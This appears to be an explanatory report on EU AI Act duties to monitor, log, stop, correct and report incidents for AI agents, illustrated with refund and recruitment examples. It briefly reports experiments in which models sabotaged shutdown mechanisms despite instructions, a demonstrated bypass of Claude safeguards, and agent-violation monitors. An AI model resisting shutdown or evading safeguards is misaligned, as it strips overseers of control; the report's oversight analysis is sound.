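# Post-market monitoring and correction duties as an alternative to live intervention in AI systems

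## What are post-market duties, and how do they differ from a right to stop a system?

Post-market duties are legal obligations that a company has for a product after releasing it. In AI law, they require companies to monitor how a system performs in use, keep logs, report serious incidents, and repair or withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe. A right to stop a system is a legal power, or a guaranteed technical ability, to halt it while it is running. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI systems sold or used in the EU, contains both, and much of it follows the pattern of older European product safety law.

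Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent handle returns. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, works out whether a refund is due and, if so, instructs the payment system to pay. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services announced agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). If someone then changes the format of the retailer's customer database, the agent might start matching orders to the wrong accounts and pay customers who returned nothing instead of those who sent their shoes back.

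An employee with the right to stop the agent can prevent further wrong payments after noticing the problem, but someone still has to claim back the money already paid. The employee may not notice for a while, because each payment is for a plausible amount and names a real customer, even though it is the wrong one.

A pre-set limit is a restriction that someone sets in advance and that works without a person reacting. The retailer could have barred the agent from paying into any account except the one that paid for the order. Each wrong refund would then have failed, however fast the agent issued them, even with nobody watching. A daily spending cap would have been cruder and would have let errors through until the agent reached it. Either limit helps only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

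The post-market duty starts from complaints and logs. Customers complain to the retailer, the retailer tells the company that sold it the agent, and that company's engineers trace the fault and fix it. The repair comes too late to help with that morning's payments. But it reaches every other retailer that runs the same agent, including those where nobody has noticed the problem, whereas a stop button would have halted the agent only at the first retailer.

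*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a similar case on a small scale. The AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic tried again months later with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, and the shop in its own offices did much better. The same system then lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. This is mixed evidence for monitoring and repair, which seems to have worked where Anthropic had watched the system but did not prevent it from failing again with new customers.

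### Agents, providers and deployers

The AI Act does not define an agent. Here, the term means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a payment interface or an email account, with little human involvement. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats the use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. For example, a chatbot that invents a refund policy misinforms the customer, but an agent with access to a payment tool could also issue the refund.

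The Act defines both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, gives the current wording. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. In the refund case, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. A retailer that builds its own agent and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

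Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU safety laws, or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas listed in an annex, such as education or the administration of justice. Intention is hard to use as a test for an agent that can do many jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its materials. Under the guidelines, a disclaimer alone is not enough if such uses remain foreseeable.

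The refund agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category. Nannini and colleagues list customer service agents that process refunds under transparency rules and data protection law, and as high-risk only where they feed into credit or insurance decisions. The example therefore shows how the mechanisms work, but the retailer would not owe most of the duties described here. Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk obligations, including those on overriding, stopping and correcting systems, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

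Corrective action means repairing, disabling, withdrawing or recalling a system that is unsafe or breaks the rules. Under the Act, withdrawal keeps a system from reaching further customers, while recall includes taking it out of service or disabling it where it already runs. If a provider withdrew the refund agent without recalling it, the agent would keep paying the wrong people in every shop that had already bought it.

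### Four moments of control

People can control an agent at four moments: before release, through pre-set limits during operation, by live intervention, and after the event. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes finer distinctions, listing a person who sets the goal, approves a plan, confirms a transaction, watches a stream of activity, intervenes during execution, inspects the result or investigates an incident. It therefore rejects the idea that a human is simply in or out of the loop. Four moments are enough to distinguish the legal tools.

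Before release, the provider tests the system and fixes the problems it finds. For most high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider do this assessment itself, without a regulator's approval. Testing is less reliable for agents because their work is open-ended. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list every action sequence an agent might produce, and that most deployers can't afford to test many-step behaviour thoroughly. For example, a provider might test its refund agent on a thousand returns without ever changing the database the agent relies on.

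Pre-set limits work because of how engineers build agents. The legal scholar Perez explains in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that a model by itself only emits a request. A conventional program around it holds the passwords and carries out the request. A cap or a blocked action in that program therefore applies regardless of what the model produces, as long as the agent cannot change the program. The same design lets an operator force a halt by revoking a password or cutting a connection, without the model's cooperation.

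That independence matters because telling an agent to stop may not be enough. Perez reviews experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those scenarios were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless tasks the rate of resistance was about 16%. Neither figure measures how often agents resist shutdown in ordinary business use, but both are reasons to put the switch where the agent cannot reach it.

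Live intervention means a person overriding, redirecting or halting a system while it acts. Confirmation prompts fall somewhere between this and a pre-set limit. For example, an agent prepares a refund and waits for a clerk to approve it. No money moves unless the clerk approves, whereas with a stop button money keeps moving until the clerk intervenes. Prompts may be safer for a handful of large payments, but with many small ones people get used to clicking yes, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

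After the event, people have more time and better evidence from logs, complaints and comparisons across many customers. But the harm has already happened, and what they can do about it depends on whether it is reversible.

### The override and the stop button in Article 14

Article 14(4) of the AI Act lists what a provider must enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to do. Under point (d), they must be able to choose not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse the output". Point (e) applies to the system as a whole. They must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

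Point (d) fits most naturally a system that gives advice, such as a credit score that a bank clerk may ignore. An agent's output is often an action. Once a refund has gone out, it is too late to disregard it, and reversing it means asking a bank or a stranger for the money. Gardhouse and colleagues make the more general point that a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and an agent that takes irreversible actions may leave none.

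The safe state in point (e) is easy to picture for refunds, where payments stop and requests wait for human staff. In other systems, it has to be designed. An abrupt stop in a process plant can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so safe shutdown there follows an ordered sequence, as Perez notes. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database could leave the records in a worse condition than letting it finish.

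Both points describe capabilities. The provider must build these capabilities in or specify measures for the deployer to take, "as appropriate and proportionate", and the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not specify who should order a halt, on what evidence, or what follows if nobody does so in time. Perez regards this as the Act's main gap on stopping a system. Gardhouse and colleagues add that deployers have no clear duty to implement the provider's oversight measures.

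This makes compliance hard to judge. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with trials. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether overseers would use it well requires giving them a system that makes errors and seeing whether they detect the errors and step in. Such trials are expensive, and results from one workplace may not apply to another.

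### Is the control real?

Critics of human oversight doubt that even a well-designed stop button gives a person control over a fast agent. If an agent takes 3,000 actions a minute, its supervisor has a fiftieth of a second for each. Mitchell and colleagues describe intermediate steps that arrive faster than overseers can meaningfully review them, and argue that long use of automation erodes the attention and skill a person needs when something goes wrong. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need usable information, enough time to judge it, and the authority and ability to change what happens. Without these, approval becomes "largely formal". On this view, the law puts a person nominally in charge who cannot in practice follow or halt what the agent does, and who then takes the blame. Legal scholars call someone in this position a "liability sponge". Perez cites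 Ben Green's study of 41 oversight policies, in which Green concluded that the policies legitimize algorithmic systems by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

The argument is stronger against reviewing every action than against halting the system. An automatic alarm can detect that an hour's refunds total ten times the usual figure without anyone reading all 3,000. Perez mentions a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations by agents three to four steps before they occurred. At 3,000 actions a minute, though, four steps take less than a tenth of a second, so the monitor would have to trigger the stop itself. It would then be a pre-set limit, with no person intervening. Few shops issue refunds nearly that fast, so the retailer's employee may well have time to act.

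The opposing proposal does not require anyone to watch the system as it runs. Regulators would judge a system by its results in use, and the provider would have to find and repair the faults. This approach has several advantages. A fault that misdirects one refund in 10,000 is invisible to a single shop but may stand out in data from 500 of them. The provider can change the system, while an overseer can only interrupt it, and responsibility falls on a company with engineers rather than on a clerk. The approach also suits products whose faults depend on where people use them. Gardhouse and colleagues, who do not propose giving up oversight, observe that the developer of an underlying model cannot fully foresee risks that arise only with a particular set of tools in a particular setting, so risk management has to continue in deployment.

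Mitchell and colleagues start from a similar difficulty but reach the opposite conclusion. Testing cannot cover everything and reviewing outputs misses errors, so in their view people must assess an agent while it runs, and companies should redesign the work to allow this, for instance by adding deliberate pauses and rotating staff. Perez worries that although existing legal institutions can stop a system once its harm is visible, they deal poorly with small harms that must be interrupted before they add up, and with catastrophic harms that unfold too quickly for a court or agency to build a record. Wrong refunds are a mild case because a retailer can usually compensate its customers, but someone still has to experience the fault before the provider learns of it.

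The two approaches overlap, because post-market law includes stops of its own. Under Article 20, a provider may have to disable or recall a system that breaks the rules, and under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of a system that it has reason to think presents a risk. A deployer can hardly suspend an agent that nobody can halt, so this duty relies on the kind of mechanism that point (e) of Article 14 requires. The stops differ in what triggers them and how far they reach. An overseer halts one running system because of something on a screen, while a provider recalls a product later, based on accumulated evidence, and for every customer at once.

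A case in June 2026 involved both stopping and repair. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a demonstrated way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a filter that blocked the bypass and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to Perez, the order rested on export control law, and Anthropic objected that nobody had shown any harm. Still, post-market duties aim for the same sequence of withdrawal, repair and return. A 19-day wait would be tolerable for some faults but far too long for others, depending on what the system can do in the meantime.

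## How does the EU AI Act make companies monitor, log and correct a system in use?

The AI Act divides responsibility for monitoring and correcting a high-risk AI system among its provider, its deployers and public authorities. The provider builds logging into the system, collects data on how it performs, and corrects or withdraws it if it breaks the rules. Each deployer monitors the system while using it and suspends use if it appears dangerous. If the companies fail to act, a market surveillance authority, the national product regulator, can order a correction or remove the system from sale.

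*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended parts of the Act in July 2026. It postponed most of Chapter III, which covers classification, logging, oversight and correction, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

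The refund agent falls outside the high-risk category, so the example here is an agent that screens job applicants. A software company sells it to employers. It reads CVs, emails applicants follow-up questions, scores them and rejects those below a threshold. Annex III covers systems intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates, so this agent is high-risk. Suppose an update to its CV-reading program makes the agent treat career breaks as missing data and give lower scores to people who took parental leave. Nobody sees an error message, and most of the rejected applicants never learn why.

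### Logs

Under Article 12, the provider must design the agent so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people notice when the agent may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider and the employer. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act also lists the minimum contents of a log, including the start and end of each use. It has no such list for recruitment, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

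This matters more for an agent than for a program that produces a single score. A provider could log only each applicant's final score, or also what the CV reader returned, which questions the agent sent and how it used the answers. In the example, the scores alone might show that people with career breaks did badly, but an engineer would need the CV reader's output to see why. Faults may still be hard to find in logs that large.

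Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the employer to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under each company's control, a phrase the Act does not define. The employer may hold little more than a list of results if the agent runs on the provider's servers, and the provider may hold nothing if it runs on the employer's. The job board and the email service also have records, which may be outside both companies' control.

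Six months is also short for recruitment. An employer that hires graduates once a year could delete one year's logs before it had the next year's to compare them with, although a longer period is arguably "appropriate" in that case. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, according to the text published by Osborne Clarke. An investigator who arrived in the third year might therefore be able to read the provider's detailed plan for monitoring the agent but not find out what the agent had done.

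### The monitoring plan

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider's monitoring system to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate the AI system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements it had to meet before release, which cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

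Checking continuous compliance takes more than counting errors. For example, the provider must declare the agent's accuracy in the instructions for use, so it needs to check whether the agent is still that accurate with this year's applicants. It also needs to check whether recruiters can still interpret and override the scores. An agent can meet these requirements at release and fail them two years later, even if nobody has modified it, because the applicants or the outside tools have changed.

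The Act does not specify how often the provider must check the system, what it should measure, or how large a fall in performance amounts to a breach. Monitoring has to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The provider also depends on the employers that deploy its system for some of the most useful information, such as how well recommended candidates did in the job and whether rejected applicants complained. Article 72 mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider "where relevant". Neither entitles the provider to a fixed set of data, so a careful provider would specify in its contracts what data employers must supply.

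The provider sets out its approach in a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced these with guidance, including a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for recruitment systems. The European Union justified the change by saying it gives providers the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. This is reasonable for products as varied as exam-grading and credit-scoring systems. But it also makes plans harder to compare, and authorities will have no binding list they can use to show that a very thin plan is incomplete.

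The provider must use what it learns from monitoring in its risk management. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process with regular review, and point (2)(c) requires the provider to evaluate further risks that the monitoring data reveal. The drafting is loose, because point (d) requires measures against risks "identified pursuant to point (a)", which covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and does not mention risks found through monitoring. The sensible reading is that a risk revealed by monitoring becomes a known risk, which the provider must deal with at the next review, but the Act doesn't set a date for that review. Article 9 is also limited to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If busy recruiters accept every score without reading the CV, for example, the provider can redesign the screen or improve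 the instructions, but it can't give the recruiters more time.

### Agents that deal with other agents

According to the European Commission's text of Article 72(2), the provider's monitoring must also examine, "where relevant", how its system interacts with other AI systems. This requirement could become important for agents.

A recruitment agent may interact with several other AI agents. An applicant might use her own agent to write her CV, answer the follow-up questions and book the interview, and the employer might use a second agent to check references. Problems can arise that no provider saw when testing its product alone. Applicants' agents might settle on whatever phrases score well, until the score measures the quality of the applicant's software. Two scheduling agents might keep cancelling each other's appointments.

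At a minimum, the sentence seems to require the provider to find out which other AI systems its agent interacts with in use, and to examine whether they change its performance or create new risks. The provider could mark logged exchanges that appear to come from software, compare the scores of the applicants behind them with other applicants' scores, and rerun the agent against simulated counterparts. The Act prescribes none of these methods. It also does not define "where relevant", but a provider would find it hard to argue that the sentence is irrelevant to an agent that exchanges messages with outsiders all day.

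The provider has little power to obtain the other side's data. Under Article 25(4), it must have a written agreement with suppliers whose models, tools or services it builds into the agent, specifying the information and technical access it needs. Tools offered to the public under open-source licences are exempt. The applicant's agent is not a supplier, so the provider sees the messages that arrive but has no right to know how that agent produced them. If two agents cause harm together while each works as designed, the Act requires each high-risk provider to analyse the interaction from its own side, but does not require any company to combine the two analyses.

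Providers should begin some of their analysis of interactions with other AI systems before release. The technical documentation has to describe possible interactions, where applicable. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse in its risk management, and the Act's definition includes misuse that results from such interactions. Monitoring then lets the provider check whether it predicted the right interactions.

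### Suspension by the employer, correction by the provider

The employer will probably be the first company able to notice the parental leave fault. Article 26(5) requires it to monitor the agent based on the provider's instructions, so the provider has considerable influence over how closely employers look. An employer is in breach if it skips a monthly comparison of rejection rates that the instructions call for, but if they contain only general advice, it is hard to identify what the employer failed to do.

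Suppose a recruiter notices that nobody on an AI agent's last four shortlists has a career break. If the employer has "reason to consider" that using the agent as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the agent and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Possible discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, and the employer does not need proof of it. A serious incident triggers a separate duty to report, with deadlines in days.

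The duty to suspend use covers risks that arise when the deployer uses the system according to the instructions. On a literal reading, an employer that ignored the instructions does not have to suspend use, although it is in breach of another duty. The Act also does not specify when an employer may switch the agent back on, or who decides.

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider to correct its system when it has reason to consider that the system does not conform to the Act, whether or not the system has harmed anyone. A provider that finds its agent's accuracy below the declared level must therefore act even if every customer is happy. It must immediately bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and it must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate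 the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

Article 20 does not define "immediately" in hours, and it lets the provider choose among the remedies "as appropriate". In the example, the provider might stop the agent from scoring career history on the first day and repair the CV reader within a week. That would probably satisfy Article 20, which concerns the system and does not require anyone to reopen past decisions. Applicants already rejected would have to rely on other provisions. Employers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, and under Article 85, anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority. Complaints might also expose the fault, but only if enough applicants suspect that something went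 wrong.

An employer with good engineers might prefer to have them repair the agent. If the repair is a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose), the employer becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes over the provider's duties. Most employers would probably rather wait for the software company to repair it.

### What the authorities can order

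If the authority takes up the case, it can request the provider's documentation and the logs under the provider's control. Article 21 requires the authority to give reasons for the request but sets no deadline for the answer. Article 74 also gives the authority full access to the documentation and the data used to train and test the system, where it needs them for its tasks. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and other methods have failed or proved insufficient.

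Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The article sets no deadline for this evaluation. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period that the authority sets. This period can be at most 15 working days, or less if the law for a particular product sets a shorter limit. The company must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, including those in other member states.

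The authority itself imposes measures only if the company fails to act adequately in that time. It then provisionally restricts or prohibits the system and notifies the other member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. If neither a member state nor the Commission objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If either objects, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide under Article 81 whether the measure is justified.

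These periods suit a product whose harm accumulates slowly. Fifteen working days is normally three weeks, and an agent that screens 1,000 applications a day could process 21,000 in that time. The Act relies on the employer to suspend the agent and the provider to correct it long before then. The authority's powers are meant for cases where neither company acts.

Articles 80 and 82 cover cases where a company believes it has done nothing wrong. Under Article 80, an authority can re-examine a provider's decision that its system is exempt from the high-risk category, and can require the provider to comply if the decision was mistaken. Article 82 applies when a high-risk system meets every requirement but still presents a risk. The authority can then set a deadline for the company to remove that risk. This power could matter a great deal for agents, because their actions are hard to foresee.

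### When the AI Office takes over

Which authority supervises a provider depends partly on who developed the underlying model. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office, a European Commission body, exclusive competence where the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. If OpenAI sold a recruitment agent built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it. If a small software company built a similar agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise that company. An employer using either agent remains under national supervision unless it belongs to the provider's group.

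Exceptions apply to AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and to certain systems supplied by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this wider enforcement role among the main changes for companies to prepare for.

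Where the AI Office has jurisdiction, it receives providers' reports of serious incidents and has the powers of a market surveillance authority. Article 75a gives it further powers. For example, it can order a company to explain its system or to retain data and documents that the Office needs. The power to order retention is useful when a company may otherwise delete its logs after six months.

A single supervisor makes sense for a company that sells the same agent in 27 countries, and one with expertise in the underlying models should understand their faults better. But dividing supervision between the AI Office and national authorities adds steps. A national authority that suspects a breach in one of these systems has to ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. A national authority investigating a system built on another company's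 model can ask the Office to enforce access if it cannot get the information it needs about that model. The Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

### Has the duty to monitor already begun?

Articles 72 (monitoring) and 73 (reporting) are in Chapter IX. The amended Article 113 postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so Chapter IX keeps the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, providers of high-risk systems have had to monitor them since that date. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply yet.

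Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, a policy tracker entry, lists both duties as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products, and describes the Omnibus as bringing the requirement forward. This is a strange effect for a law meant to give companies more time, but a change of wording probably explains it. The original Act delayed the classification rule for regulated products "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until August 2027. The Omnibus replaced this with a reference to Chapter III alone, so the delay no longer covers the monitoring duty. The unofficial website artificialintelligenceact.eu also follows the chapters. Its *Article 79* page dates the authorities' powers from August 2026, and its *Article 12* page dates the logging duty from 2027 or 2028.

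Law firms and policy groups mostly describe the high-risk regime as starting after August 2026. Orrick gives 2 December 2027 for the obligations on Annex III systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same date for the requirements. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the rules for which enforcement began in August as those on prohibited practices, general-purpose models, transparency and AI literacy. The European Commission's online text of Article 72 marks the amended paragraph but gives no start date.

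The arguments for the later date are stronger. Article 72 requires a provider to evaluate compliance with requirements that do not yet bind it, so it has nothing to evaluate until they do. Article 111(2) also supports the later date, because it exempts systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date from everything in the Act except its prohibitions, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. A recruitment agent on sale today therefore could not owe Article 72 duties before December 2027. The Omnibus also tells the Commission to write equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 into machinery law by 2 August 2028, a date the European Union explains as aligning machinery with the high-risk rules. That date would be an odd choice if lawmakers thought the original articles had started to apply two years earlier. A court could still prefer the literal text, but the answer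 matters little to a provider that already monitors its system.

### Older systems

Article 111(2) exempts a high-risk system from these duties if it reaches the market before they start to apply to it, for as long as nobody significantly changes its design. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the cut-off follows the two new dates, so a recruitment agent launched in November 2027 would qualify. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

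Under the European Union's recitals, the exemption also covers units sold later, provided their design is unchanged and at least one unit of the same "type and model" was lawfully on the market in time. This is easy to apply to a lift, since a manufacturer makes the same model for years, but much harder to apply to an agent, whose provider may change its instructions every week and replace the underlying model twice a year. The Act has no separate definition of a significant design change. Replacing the model looks like one, since it can alter almost everything the agent does, and adding a tool might be one as well.

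Frequent updates may bring most commercial agents under the Act fairly quickly. But the rule also gives providers a reason not to fix deep faults in exempt agents. A provider that finds such a fault can leave the design alone and stay exempt, or redesign the agent and take on the full set of duties. Other laws, such as those on discrimination, may still push it towards the repair.

### Agents outside the high-risk categories

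These duties will never apply to many agents, whatever their age, because the high-risk categories depend on a system's purpose, not how much it can do. An agent that writes and installs software, orders supplies, trades shares or manages an executive's email does not fall into any of the eight Annex III areas merely by doing so, even if it has access to a company's servers and bank account. A simple program that ranks CVs is high-risk even though it cannot act on anything.

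Some agents used in the areas listed in Annex III are not high-risk. In critical infrastructure, Annex III covers only safety components. The Omnibus clarified that a system used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as automation or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules maintenance at a power company could therefore be a safety component or not, depending on its use and the effects of its failure. A provider can also claim an exemption for a system that performs a narrow procedural task or prepares an assessment that people make, if it poses no significant risk. The recruitment agent could not use this exemption, because systems that profile people are always high-risk, but a tool that only sorts applications by date might qualify.

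General-purpose agents can also shift these duties to companies that did not build them. If an employer uses an office assistant to screen job applicants, and its provider never intended it for recruitment, the employer has changed the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The employer is then responsible for logging, the monitoring plan and corrective action, for an agent it perhaps cannot inspect. The original provider must normally help with information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. In that case, the employer must correct the agent without this help, even though the original provider is better able to correct it.

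In 2026, the European Union added a list of technologies to the Act that includes "Agentic AI". However, the list only describes the expertise of the bodies that assess certain systems before release, and it does not classify any agent as high-risk.

The Commission can add new uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas. When it does, it must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it, and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. It cannot count outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. By August 2028, the Commission must also report on whether the Act needs more areas, which would require new legislation.

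Until then, authorities have weaker tools for agents outside the high-risk categories. Article 79 covers any AI system that presents a risk, but an authority can order corrections under it only after finding a breach, and few of the Act's rules apply to these agents. Article 82 covers systems that are dangerous even though they comply, but only if they are high-risk. The EU's general market surveillance law also applies to AI systems and may fill part of the gap. Under Article 93, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the general-purpose model an agent runs on, where necessary and appropriate. That would stop a dangerous purchasing agent, along with every other product that depends on the same model.

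## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how soon?

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider whose high-risk AI system causes serious harm must report it to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The provider has at most 15 days to report, 10 if someone has died, and 2 for certain harms to infrastructure or to people in several countries. It must report even if it has already repaired the fault, since authorities use the reports to spot dangerous patterns. Like the monitoring duty, this duty probably won't apply before December 2027. Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty, which the European Commission can already enforce.

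### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms: death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

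Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, a malfunction "leads to" harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. The malfunction can cause harm indirectly, through a person's actions. In the draft's examples, a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan and harms the patient, and an employer considers only the applicants that a biased recruitment system has selected. Indirect causes matter for AI agents because their actions often affect people through other programs and employees. If a recruitment agent and a separate reference-checking agent together produce an unlawful rejection, each is a cause under this test, and both providers might have to report it.

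The draft excludes harm that results from users' unexpected errors, so a provider might blame the clerk who approved its agent's mistake. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the example of the doctor, and errors caused by approval fatigue are easy to foresee.

The Act's definition omits the word "serious" for breaches of fundamental rights, so read literally it would cover any breach. The European Commission proposes to count only breaches that interfere significantly with these rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. This would spare authorities many minor reports. However, a provider may not know the scale of a breach until it has investigated, and a grave injustice to one person could go unreported because the duty would not cover it.

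The infrastructure category is also narrow, because the disruption has to be irreversible. The draft's examples include damage that requires physical rebuilding and the permanent loss of patient records. A power cut that engineers repair in six hours would not qualify, although a death during it might. The draft also seems to contradict itself. It first treats some disruptions that companies report under EU cybersecurity law as serious incidents under the AI Act too, but later limits reports about AI in critical infrastructure to breaches of fundamental rights, on the ground that other laws cover the rest. Article 73(9) grants that exemption only to providers that have equivalent reporting duties themselves, and a software company that sells an agent to a grid operator may not have them.

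A final version of the guidance could settle such points. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final text to apply from August 2026. At the end of May 2026, the Commission's consultation page still had only the draft, and no final version appears to have been published by December.

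### When the deadline starts

Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. In any case, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, even if it is still investigating. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident.

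The two-day limit applies to irreversible infrastructure disruption and to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly an unlawful practice that harms people's collective interests in several member states. In each case, the provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

It is not entirely clear when a provider becomes "aware". A harm is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it, so a provider that knows about the harm but has not yet linked it to its system could argue that it is not aware of one. An authority would probably reject this argument from a provider that had ignored complaints. The larger weakness is that the 15-day reporting period does not start while the harm goes unnoticed.

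After receiving the provider's report, the authority has seven days to take "appropriate measures". The Act refers to Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance regulation for these measures. That article covers products that present a serious risk, and provides for withdrawal, recall or a ban if nothing else would remove the risk. A week is a short time to evaluate an agent, and the Act does not make clear whether opening an investigation counts as an appropriate measure. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, inform the national bodies that protect them.

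If the AI Office receives the report instead, the European Union requires it to pass the information to the authority in the state where the provider or its legal representative is based. That may not be the state where people were harmed.

### One fault, day by day

The recruitment agent with the faulty CV reader shows how these periods fit together. In this example, the rules on high-risk systems apply, a national authority supervises the provider, and one employer uses the agent to screen 1,000 applications a day.

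On day 1, the provider releases the update, and the agent rejects its first applicant because of a period of parental leave. No deadline starts, because neither company knows about this. By the end of day 30, the agent has screened 30,000 applications for this employer.

On day 31, a recruiter notices that the shortlists contain nobody with a career break. The employer suspends the agent, checks a sample of the rejected applications and finds dozens of qualified people, most of them women. This may well be indirect sex discrimination on a large scale, which would make it a serious incident even under the draft's narrow reading.

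On day 32, the employer informs the provider and the authority. The Act requires deployers to do this "immediately", which the European Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider had not answered within another 24 hours, the employer would have had to take over its reporting duties. The provider does answer, so its 15 days begin, ending on day 47. Its Article 20 duty to correct the system also applies at once, so it turns off career-history scoring for every customer on day 32.

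On day 36, the provider's engineers reproduce the fault, which establishes the causal link. The provider must now report immediately, even though the deadline is 11 days away. The authority then has until day 43 to take measures. If the engineers had found nothing and the provider had waited until the deadline, the report would have arrived on day 47 and the authority would have had until day 54.

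In this example, the harm ends on day 31 at the first employer and on day 32 everywhere else, well before the formal report. If neither company had acted, the agent could have screened another 23,000 applications for the first employer alone between the recruiter's discovery and day 54. The report is more useful afterwards, when it lets the authority check that the repair works, ask what happened to the rejected applicants, and find out whether other products use the same CV reader.

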